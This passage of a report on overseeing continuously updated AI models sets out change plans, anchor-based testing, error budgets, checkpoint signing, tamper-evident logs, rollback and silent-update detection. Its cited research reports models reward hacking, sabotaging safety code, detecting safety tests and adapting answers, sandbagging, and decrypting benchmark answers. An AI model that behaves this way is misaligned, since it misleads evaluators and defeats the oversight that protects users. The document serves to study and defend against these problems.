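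Specifying what a coding assistant should never do is also harder than counting misclassified digits. A certificate of 86% average accuracy allows some errors, and an attacker could try to concentrate them on one customer. A model with a backdoor could also meet the certificate if the trigger never appears in the test examples. For now, the method looks more useful for a small filter that checks a language model's inputs or outputs than for the language model itself.

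### A plan for a coding assistant

A company can still write a plan that relies on ordinary tests. The example below is for an imaginary coding assistant that updates every five hours. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would need to justify its own.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The assistant writes, edits and explains code at a user's request. The plan doesn't cover new tools or unattended work on live systems. |
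| Permitted change | The company may retrain the weights using the approved reward function, data filters and training code. |
| Data | Sessions come only from users who allow training. One account may supply at most 20 sessions per cycle. |
| Usefulness | The new version solves at least 98% as many hidden programming tasks as the launch version. |
| Safety | It complies with at most 1% of 3,000 requests for malware, and writes insecure code in at most 5% of 2,000 security-sensitive tasks. |
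| New abilities | If its score for finding security flaws rises 10 points above the launch version's, the update waits for a fresh decision. |
| Failure | A failed version doesn't ship. Two failures in a row suspend the loop. |
| Notice | Users can see the version number and a record of changes in test results. |
| Expiry | The plan ends after 90 days, or about 430 updates. |

Each account is limited to a fixed number of sessions because the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggested that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. Unlike the other limits, the limit on new abilities stops the model when it performs too well. It covers cases like that of the patient monitor that learned to predict emergencies.

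Four people, or the teams they lead, divide the work.

| Role | What this person does | What this person can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Writes the limits and explains the reason for each one | Train or release a model |
| Loop operator | Runs the training and releases versions that pass | Change the limits or see the hidden tests |
| Compliance checker | Runs the tests and compares the results and settings with the plan | Change the model or the pass marks |
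| Duty officer | Suspends the loop at any time and restores an accepted version | Restart the loop alone |

If the assistant starts asking users needless questions, as Composer did, the loop operator may find the cause in the reward function and have a repair ready within an hour. But she can't install it herself, because the plan covers only the approved reward. The duty officer suspends the loop and restores last week's version. The drafter then works out what the new reward would encourage, and the compliance checker tests a trial version. Users have a slightly older assistant for a day or two, which is tolerable.

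The compliance checker also handles failed tests. If the operator thinks a test failed because a server crashed, the checker looks at the server's records and decides whether to repeat the test. This keeps the operator from rerunning the test until her version passes by chance.

The duty officer and the operator need to report to different managers. Otherwise, a manager whose bonus depends on frequent updates could decide whether stopping them was justified.

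### Who controls the limits

A serious objection to this arrangement is that whoever writes the plan's limits makes one decision that covers 430 updates. When people approved every release, an insider had to get each harmful version past them. Under a plan, a drafter who wanted the assistant to write vulnerable code could set the permitted rate at 15% instead of 5%, and the harmful versions could then ship even if everyone else did their jobs perfectly.

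The four roles don't solve this, because none of them approves the limits. The plan needs a fifth person who had no part in writing it and can reject it. The FDA's system has this separation, since the manufacturer drafts the plan and the agency authorises a numbered version. The manufacturer generally can't change that version without going back to the agency.

Even a careful approver could miss a loose limit in a technical document. She can test the plan by asking a separate team to try to train a harmful model that satisfies every limit in it. If the team succeeds, for example with a model that inserts a security flaw for a particular customer, the approver learns what the tests fail to catch before the first real update ships. If the team fails, she has some evidence that the limits are adequate, though a more skilful attacker might still get around them.

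Vague wording in a plan lets whoever interprets it decide which changes are allowed. If a plan permits "minor adjustments" to the reward, the loop operator will probably decide what counts as minor, usually in a hurry. The edit that would drop Tab's threshold to 10% might look minor. A better plan would list the permitted values and treat everything else as outside the plan.

Approving limits therefore concentrates power, but the limits are set out in a short text that several people can read and debate. If reviewers instead had to rush a decision on every checkpoint, an insider might find it easier to get one bad checkpoint past them than to get a limit that allows 15% insecure code past someone who has a week to question it.

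That advantage depends on the approver being free to refuse. A medical manufacturer can't overrule the FDA, but a chief executive who wants a faster release could replace an internal approver or tell her to accept a looser limit. The company can make this harder by having the approver report to the board and requiring a written reason for every exception. For the most dangerous abilities, an outside body would be a stronger check if it could withhold approval and had enough access to test the limits itself.

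## Testing a long series of updates

Every update in a long series can pass its tests while the model gets steadily worse. Suppose a gate compares each new version with the one before it, and allows the refusal rate on harmful requests to fall by up to 0.1 percentage points. If the launch version refuses 99% of these requests and each update lowers the rate by 0.1 points, then after 100 updates the model refuses 89% and complies with 11 times as many harmful requests as at launch. At Composer's pace, 100 updates would take three weeks.

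The gate can't reject every update that scores lower than the previous version, because test scores vary by chance. If two versions are equally good, the newer one will score lower about half the time. Testers therefore allow drops up to some limit, but each update in a series can lower the score by that much again.

### Comparing each update with an anchor version

Testers can prevent this by comparing every update with the same anchor version, a fixed checkpoint that has passed a full evaluation. If the gate in the example allowed a drop of at most half a point from the anchor, it would stop the sixth update. Five slightly worse versions would already have shipped, but the total decline would stay within a chosen limit.

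China's medical device regulator uses this kind of comparison. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer that retrains a model on new data must check whether the model's performance shows a statistically significant difference from that of the last registered version. If it does, the manufacturer must submit the change for review. Otherwise, it can handle the update through its own quality system. Because each update is compared with the last registered version, ten small retrainings can't add up to a large change that the regulator never sees.

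A weakness of the rule is that a small test rarely finds a significant difference. With 200 cases per version, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 86% wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level, but with 2,000 cases it easily would. A manufacturer that tests less is therefore more likely to conclude that its change is minor. A safer gate would require the manufacturer to show that the new version is worse than the anchor by no more than an agreed margin.

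### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug can be approved even if it is slightly worse than the latest approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in diagnostic software that updates under a plan approved in advance. They called an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five percentage points and at least one of them improved. They counted an approval as bad if the new version failed this standard against any earlier approved version.

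The table compares their six policies. For the first two kinds of proposal, it shows the final version's sensitivity, followed in brackets by the highest average number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. The last column shows the average sensitivity over the whole run, which is higher when good updates arrive sooner.

| Policy | When it accepts an update | Slowly worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals | Quickly improving proposals |
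|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% (0) | 69.7% (0) | 68.2% |
| Blind | Always | Not shown | 71.1% (15.0) | 79.0% |
| Reset | If acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% (1.18) | 80.1% (0.02) | 77.1% |
| Baseline | If acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% (0.06) | 74.9% (6.30) | 77.9% |
| BAC | If acceptable compared with all approved versions, within an error budget | 77.8% (0) | 79.9% (0) | 75.3% |
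| BABR | As BAC, with more budget after clear improvements | 77.7% (0) | 79.9% (0) | 75.7% |

In the first experiment, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Each update looked like a fair trade on its own. Reset accepted about nine proposals over 200 rounds, and the final model was about seven points worse on both measures. With Baseline, which used the first version as its anchor, the model ended within about a point of where it started.

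The second experiment shows how a simple anchor can fail. The proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Once the model was far better than the first version, a proposal could be worse than the current model and still beat the first version, so Baseline accepted about 42 updates, many of them bad.

An anchor therefore protects only the quality the model had when someone chose the anchor. The FDA's second comparison, with the most recent version, wouldn't prevent a model that had improved a lot from declining in small steps. A further comparison with the best version so far would detect that decline. A company also needs to compare each new anchor with the old ones. If it chose a new anchor every 90 days and let each one's refusal rate be one point lower than the last, the rate could fall by four points a year.

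Stricter policies delay good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity was 79.0% under Blind but 75.3% under BAC. In another simulation, where the developer retrained a model on a growing set of data, the averages were 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC, although both policies ended at about 95%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without substantially reducing the ability to approve good updates. That conclusion is reasonable for the final models, but less so for the simulated patients whose doctors were still using an older version.

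The policies also need stable conditions. When the relative merits of different versions kept changing, BAC approved updates that looked good at the time, and its average sensitivity was 2.5 points below that of a model nobody updated. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. A coding assistant's users ask for different things whenever a new programming tool becomes popular. If testers keep their prompts the same, the prompts will slowly become less like real use.

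### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the anchor version gives harmful answers to 0.1% of test prompts, and testers want to know whether a new version's rate has risen to 0.2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

n = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

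Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, 0.001 and 0.002. The values z<sub>1</sub> = 1.645 and z<sub>2</sub> = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. So:

n = 6.18 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 18,500

If the new version gave harmful answers at twice the anchor's rate, the testers would expect about 37 from the new version and 18 from the anchor. A much smaller test couldn't reliably distinguish that difference from chance.

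Testers can store the anchor's answers and reuse them, so they mainly need to run 18,500 prompts on each new checkpoint. At 4.8 checkpoints a day, this comes to about 89,000 prompts a day. If a prompt and its answer take 2,000 tokens, each test uses 37 million tokens, which is little compared with the billions in one Composer training cycle. If the prompts instead started long agent sessions of 200,000 tokens each, a test would use 3.7 billion tokens, perhaps as many as the training itself.

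Judging the answers is harder. Reading 89,000 answers a day at a minute each would take about 185 full-time employees. A program could do it, but even rare grading errors matter when harmful answers are so uncommon. If the program wrongly marked 0.5% of safe answers as harmful, the two rates would appear to be about 0.6% and 0.7%, and the test would need roughly 80,000 prompts per version. The company could instead have a person reread only the answers that the program flags. There would be 110 to 130 of these per checkpoint, which would take about two hours to read. This method would be reliable as long as the program missed few harmful answers.

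With an anchor, slow decline can be detected using far fewer prompts. By the same formula, detecting a single fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 98.9% takes about 128,000 prompts per version. After ten such falls the rate is 98%, and detecting the difference from the anchor takes only about 1,800.

An anchor also gives testers more chances to catch a sudden fault. If an update doubles the number of harmful answers and testers miss it, comparing the next version with the previous one won't reveal the fault, because both versions have it. A comparison with the anchor could reveal it at any later checkpoint.

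### Spreading an error budget over many tests

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a loop like Composer's would stop for no reason about once every four days, but missing one doubling in five is worse. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the 5% is instead the chance of accepting an unacceptable update. Such a test needs about as many prompts, though it still isn't strict enough for a long series. An insider who submitted 100 unacceptable updates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, would have a 99% chance of getting at least one through.

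An error budget caps the average number of bad approvals across a whole series of updates. Suppose a company sets the cap at 0.2 for the 430 updates in the imaginary assistant's 90-day plan, even if every proposed update is bad. If it divides the budget equally, each test can have at most a 0.2 / 430 ≈ 0.05% chance of accepting a bad update. Keeping the same statistical power would take about 2.8 times as many prompts, or some 52,000 per version.

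Each test under BAC uses part of a budget, and that part becomes available again once the test falls outside a moving window. Feng and colleagues allowed 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds, or about 1.3% per test if spread evenly. Fifteen rounds take more than a year for a device that updates monthly but only three days for a five-hour loop, where the same rule would permit nearly six bad approvals in 430 updates. A company should therefore choose the window based on how many bad versions it could tolerate in a year.

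The budget has to cover every attempt, including failed versions that the training team changes slightly and resubmits.

Feng and colleagues found that their automatic policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing performance. They suggest having experts analyse the software thoroughly every couple of years and using an automatic policy in between. The imaginary assistant needs a thorough review much more often, because it gets as many updates in 90 days as a device updated monthly would get in 36 years.

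### Harmless-looking training can weaken safety

A larger sample doesn't help if testers measure the wrong behaviour, and training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. Qi, Zeng and colleagues provided some of the early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Training it instead on Alpaca, a public collection of mostly harmless instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%.

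GPT-3.5 Turbo is out of date, but later work found a more surprising effect in stronger models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone can't have caused it. The model seems to have learned something more general from the assistant's apparent intentions.

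This matters for a coding assistant that learns from its users. In Hillel and colleagues' simulation, an attacker's votes were enough to make a model prefer insecure code. It is an open question whether votes could also produce the wider effect.

Reward hacking can have similar consequences. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. Further safety training made the model behave well in ordinary chats, but it stayed misaligned in some agentic tasks.

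The researchers had deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that Composer's broken tool calls did any wider harm. But it does suggest that a company that finds a reward hack should both fix the loophole and test the model's general behaviour, including on agentic tasks.

Long reinforcement learning may bring problems of its own, and an update loop is reinforcement learning with no planned end. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went on. However, nobody appears to have published refusal rates across hundreds of consecutive updates to a live model, so it is unknown whether safety declines in practice, or how fast.

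These findings are a good reason not to use the size of an update to decide whether it needs review. Ten examples are very little data, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter. A large update that teaches a model a new programming language, however, might not change its safety behaviour. A large change can justify an extra review, but no update should skip the normal tests because it is small. Better triggers for review are a newly discovered reward hack and any worsening on safety tests compared with the anchor, in addition to the changes to rewards, filters and data sources that already fall outside the imaginary plan.

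### Tests that leak into the training data

A test loses its value when the model has already seen the questions, as happened when part of CursorBench's source material entered Grok 4.5's training data. Answers can also leak onto the public web, where an agent may find them during the test. For example, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, and decrypted the answers.

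An update loop creates new ways for tests to leak. If a tester runs hidden prompts through the ordinary product, the data pipeline may collect them as a user's session. The same can happen if an engineer pastes a failed test into the coding assistant. Testers should run checkpoints on machines that the pipeline can't read. They can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in each test file so that filters can find stray copies. The string won't help if someone describes the test in their own words.

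Engineers can also learn about the tests from the results. If they know exactly which prompts a version failed, they can train it on similar ones, and its score may then improve more than its behaviour. They learn a little even from a bare pass or fail, and over 430 updates they could learn a lot about what it takes to pass.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test as a test even if the test has been kept secret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short. It also discusses test awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary based on press coverage, says the main point is that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adapt their answers, as in the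 CodeBot example.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that test awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of US models.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Merely telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description shifted its results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's score may therefore depend on its guess about the purpose of the test, and a gate could block a good update because the new version guessed wrong.

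Other evidence suggests that some models behave better when they know what testers are looking for. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The Fable 5.2 result fits Hsu and Arnesen's fairly well, because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

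The two Fable models show how test recognition can distort an anchor comparison. Without the added line, the newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one. With the line, the difference was 46 points, so a test that both models recognised would have shown twice the improvement. Test recognition could also hide a decline if a later version behaved worse with users but had learned to behave well in tests.

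*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model and found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An approver needs that information to know how far to trust a passing score.

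In an update loop, testers could run the same tasks with and without an obvious sign of testing, on both the anchor and each new version. If the difference between the results grows, the test is becoming less reliable, and testers could replace it with realistic tasks based on sessions from users who allow this. The comparison should include capability tests, because a model could deliberately underperform, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*, and stay below the imaginary plan's limit on finding security flaws while becoming much better at finding them.

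### Who should hold the hidden tests

The hidden tests should stay with the compliance checker from the imaginary assistant's plan, who doesn't train the model or choose its rewards. She receives each checkpoint, runs the tests on separate machines and tells the training team only whether it passed and, if it failed, which broad kind of behaviour got worse. Engineers repairing a fault would like more detail, so she can give them a few failed prompts as examples, as long as she then removes those prompts from the hidden set and writes new ones.

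She should also keep a second set in reserve and use it only when the company chooses a new anchor. Hundreds of routine results would then reveal nothing directly about the reserve. If versions keep passing the routine tests but a proposed anchor fails the reserve, the training team has probably fitted the model to the routine tests, intentionally or not.

The checker could leak prompts or drop an inconvenient test, so a second person should approve changes to either set. Outsiders can check whether the tests are good. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

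Such access is valuable because outside evaluators have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late for problems that arise earlier in development. A model that keeps learning has no final checkpoint, and at Composer's pace about 200 versions would appear during a six-week visit. An outside body could provide a more lasting arrangement by holding the reserve set and running it on every proposed anchor, so that nobody at the company, including its chief executive, could show the prompts to the trainers.

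## Tying the weights in service to an approval: signatures, logs and rollback

An approval covers one exact set of weights, so the servers must load only the file that the approver accepted. Engineers can enforce this with a hash, a fingerprint that servers compare before loading a checkpoint, and a digital signature, which shows who accepted it.

### What a signature on a checkpoint proves

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker can't adjust a tampered checkpoint until its hash matches the approved one's.

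The approver signs the file's hash with a private key that only she holds, because the hash alone doesn't show who approved the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for these signatures, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program lists the hash of every file in the model, including its configuration and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and signs the list. If any of those files is swapped, the signature check fails.

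Signing a model suits the old handoff from training to deployment well. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a foundation model usually isn't the team that deploys it. A signature lets the deploying team confirm that it received the model the training team made.

The approval lapses with every training step in an update loop. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, says producers should sign again whenever they retrain, fine-tune or compress a model. At Composer's pace that means about 1,750 signatures a year, so software would have to do most of the signing. A signature proves very little if the software signs whatever the training program produces, so the company has to decide what must happen before the software may use the key.

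CoSAI recommends signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between. Servers should then check the signature just before they load the model. But signing huge checkpoints is slow, and Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that Google's signing library left checkpoint signing off by default for this reason. Hashing parts of a file in parallel shortens the delay, and a company that deploys every checkpoint can't reasonably skip signing.

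### Signing the history of each update

CoSAI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, about how someone produced it, and about its properties, such as a test score. An update loop needs all three, and a company could combine them in one signed record for each checkpoint. A record for version 212 of the imaginary coding assistant might contain the following.

| Entry | Content | Who or what signs it |
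|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of version 212's files | Training platform |
| Parent | Hash of version 211 | Training platform |
| Data | Hash of the training batch; version of the filter | Data pipeline |
| Rules | Version of the reward function; hash of the training code | Training platform |
| Tests | Scores for version 212 and the anchor version | Compliance checker |
| Authority | Number and expiry date of the approved plan | The plan's approver |

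Before loading version 212, each server checks that the signatures are valid, that the scores are within the plan's limits, and that version 211 has its own valid record. If any check fails, the server keeps running its current version.

Suppose the loop operator retrains the assistant with a reward function that the plan doesn't cover. The new checkpoint might pass every test, but the servers would reject it because its record lists an unapproved reward version. This check works only if the training platform fills in that entry, because an operator who could type it herself could enter the approved version's number.

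Software developers have a scale for this problem, called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA's *Build* sets out the levels, which apply to the step that turns source code into a finished program:

- **Level 0** requires nothing.
- **Level 1** requires a record of how someone built the program. It helps to catch mistakes, but anyone can easily forge it.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted platform to create and sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Forging the record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
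- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform, on which the people running a build can't reach the signing keys or interfere with other builds. This protects against tampering during the build as well.

The operator who types in a false reward version would succeed at Level 1 and should fail at Level 3. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the higher levels particularly hard to reach for models, because training is slow, uses a lot of computing and is difficult to isolate. Many training libraries also let engineers add data or code to a running job, as Composer 2's did. If they do, a record that lists only what the job started with would be wrong.

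An auditor also can't easily check a record by repeating the training. With some ordinary software, she can rebuild the program from its source code and see whether the hashes match. Training is much harder to reproduce exactly. A second run with the same code and data may produce slightly different weights and therefore an entirely different hash, so she has to trust the platform that wrote the record.

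### Refusing unapproved software at Google

Google has long blocked software that lacks a valid record from running on its servers. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check, which is built into Borg, the system that runs Google's services. An engineer other than the author reviews each code change. An isolated build system then builds the program and signs a certificate listing the sources it used. When someone tries to deploy the program, Borg's central controller checks it against the service's policy and issues the credentials the program needs only if the program complies. The check applies even to employees who have permission to deploy.

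Editing the policy is itself a code change that someone else must review. Software also checks running programs at least once a day, in case the policy has changed since they started.

In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the check but has to give a written reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies both the service's owners and Google's central security team. This arrangement could work almost unchanged in an update loop, since it allows fast repairs without letting anyone make them secretly.

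The comparison is weaker for the models themselves. Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says is poorly suited to human review before deployment. It uses other controls but doesn't describe them. The document dates from May 2024, and in November 2025 Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented Binary Authorization as Google's way of verifying where its code comes from.

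### What a valid record leaves open

| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one whose hash someone recorded | Who approved the file |
| Signature | Someone used a particular key to accept the file | Whether the signer examined it, or whether a thief used the key |
| SLSA Level 3 | A protected platform made the file in the recorded way | Whether the data and code were any good |
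| Binary Authorization | The program met the service's policy | Whether the policy was strict enough, or the reviewers noticed a problem |
| Signed test result | The checker recorded this score for this checkpoint | How the model behaves outside the test |

Signatures and logs can't show that an approved process produced a well-behaved model. The Composer checkpoints that learned to make broken tool calls could have had perfect records, because Cursor's engineers had chosen the filter and the reward that caused the problem. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Signing does stop anyone from quietly replacing the model that the approver accepted, and it gives investigators a place to start if the model behaves badly.

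NVIDIA is the clearest current example of an AI developer that signs its models. According to CoSAI, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In 2024 Google was adopting signed records for its own models, so that an insider couldn't overwrite the weights undetected.

Customers who download NVIDIA's models can check the signatures themselves, but they can't do this for a model that stays on its developer's servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None published a way for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one evaluated for safety. Some may well sign checkpoints internally, but the public can't tell whether they do.

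### A log that the training team can't edit

Signed records are useful to investigators only if nobody can delete or replace them. An append-only log allows new entries but no changes to old ones. A common design links the entries by their hashes:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(r<sub>n</sub>, h<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here r<sub>n</sub> is the record for update n, H is the hash function, and h<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous entry's hash. If someone edits the record for update 50, h<sub>50</sub> changes, and so does every later hash.

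Someone who controlled the whole log could still edit update 50 and recalculate everything after it. To detect that, the company can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. A rewritten log would no longer match the auditor's hashes.

The security team should run the log, and the training team should be able to read it but not write to it directly. The training platform and the compliance checker would each sign their entries with separate keys, kept in hardware that the training team can't access. The servers should refuse any checkpoint whose record isn't in the log. Otherwise an insider could avoid leaving a trace by never submitting a record.

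Suppose a customer reports on day 80 that the assistant has started writing code that doesn't check file names, which lets attackers read private files. By then the model has had about 384 updates. Investigators test version 192. If it writes safe code, the problem began later, so they test version 288, and so on. Each test halves the range, so nine tests are enough because 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, which is more than 384.

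The investigators find that version 251 was the first to write the unsafe code. Its record lists the usual reward function but a new version of the data filter, and the log shows who wrote and approved the filter. They then retrain version 250 with the old filter. If the unsafe code disappears, the new filter was probably the cause, though they should repeat the comparison because training is partly random.

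This halving method assumes that the behaviour appeared at one point and stayed. If unsafe code became slightly more common with each of 60 updates, the search would still end at one version, but blaming that version would be a mistake. Investigators would do better to measure the rate of unsafe code at regular intervals and look for a rule that was in force throughout the increase.

Once they know that version 251 is faulty, they can also use the log to list every later version, customer adapter or other model that descends from it. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend keeping such records partly so that a company whose training platform has been attacked can quickly identify which models to examine and retrain.

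The paper leaves open how much detail to keep about the training data. Recording every example in a dataset takes far more space than recording only its name, but the company could use the full record to determine whether training had used a particular customer's session.

### What rollback needs

A company can restore an earlier version only if it has kept a copy. If Composer's trillion weights took one byte each, saving every checkpoint in full would use about 1,750 terabytes a year. Saving one full copy a week and only the changes in between would use around 60 terabytes, assuming five gigabytes per update, which is about the size Cursor reported for Composer 2's simulated training. One damaged set of changes would make every version that depends on it unusable, and the weekly copies limit how many versions would be lost.

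The training team shouldn't be able to delete these copies, and someone outside it must be able to restore them without asking permission. In the imaginary assistant's plan, the duty officer has this role. She also needs the prompts and tools that went with the old version, since a model may work badly with software designed for its successor. The company should rehearse the whole procedure so that it finds out before an emergency if the saved copy won't load.

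A model version that the company withdrew for writing insecure code still has a valid signature, so an insider could reload it to bring the flaw back. Servers therefore need a list of withdrawn versions to refuse, and the training team shouldn't control that list either.

Rolling back a model also doesn't undo the output it has already produced. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, users had already received answers from it.

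User data is harder to deal with. Suppose a customer's confidential file entered the training data for version 100, and the company finds out at version 300. Restoring version 290 wouldn't help, because the file influenced that version's weights too. The company would have to go back to version 99 and give up 201 updates.

The company could try to repeat those updates without the file, but the later sessions came from models that had already trained on it, and some of their answers may contain parts of it. Those sessions would also be off-policy for the restored model. The saved copies of versions 100 to 300 still hold whatever the model learned from the file, so keeping them for rollback can preserve data that a user wants deleted. A company has to set a date for destroying old versions and accept that investigators can't examine them after that.

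### Detecting silent updates from outside

Customers can't inspect a hosted model's weights, but they can send it the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in hosted models' behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports their finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June of that year.

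Chishti and colleagues misleadingly say this happened without any version change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions compared were explicitly different. The result is good evidence that an update can break a customer's software, but it doesn't show that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version. The measure is also strict, since a working program fails if the model puts explanatory text around it.

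*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test to check whether a service is running the same model as a reference copy. It collects answers from both and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the two models probably differ.

The test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different results from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The method can also compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier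 ones.

Hourly checks need a cheaper test. Some services report log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. They tested this on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar results from text alone. They look for prompts where two tokens tie as the model's most likely answer. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that the model always gives the same one. If the ties are exactly even, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times on one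 prompt, and about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five prompts they use.

The table compares the methods. Its third column gives the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row comes from a wider range of models and changes, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

| Method | What the service must provide | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
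|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Model equality testing does worse here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because many of the changes are much smaller, some only a single step of fine-tuning. For every method in the first three rows, LoRA adapters were harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning, which matters if a company updates only an adapter.

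Both cheaper methods detected apparent changes in real services. Tracking log probabilities on 189 services for more than four months produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None appeared in the 19 OpenAI services. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The tied prompts detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

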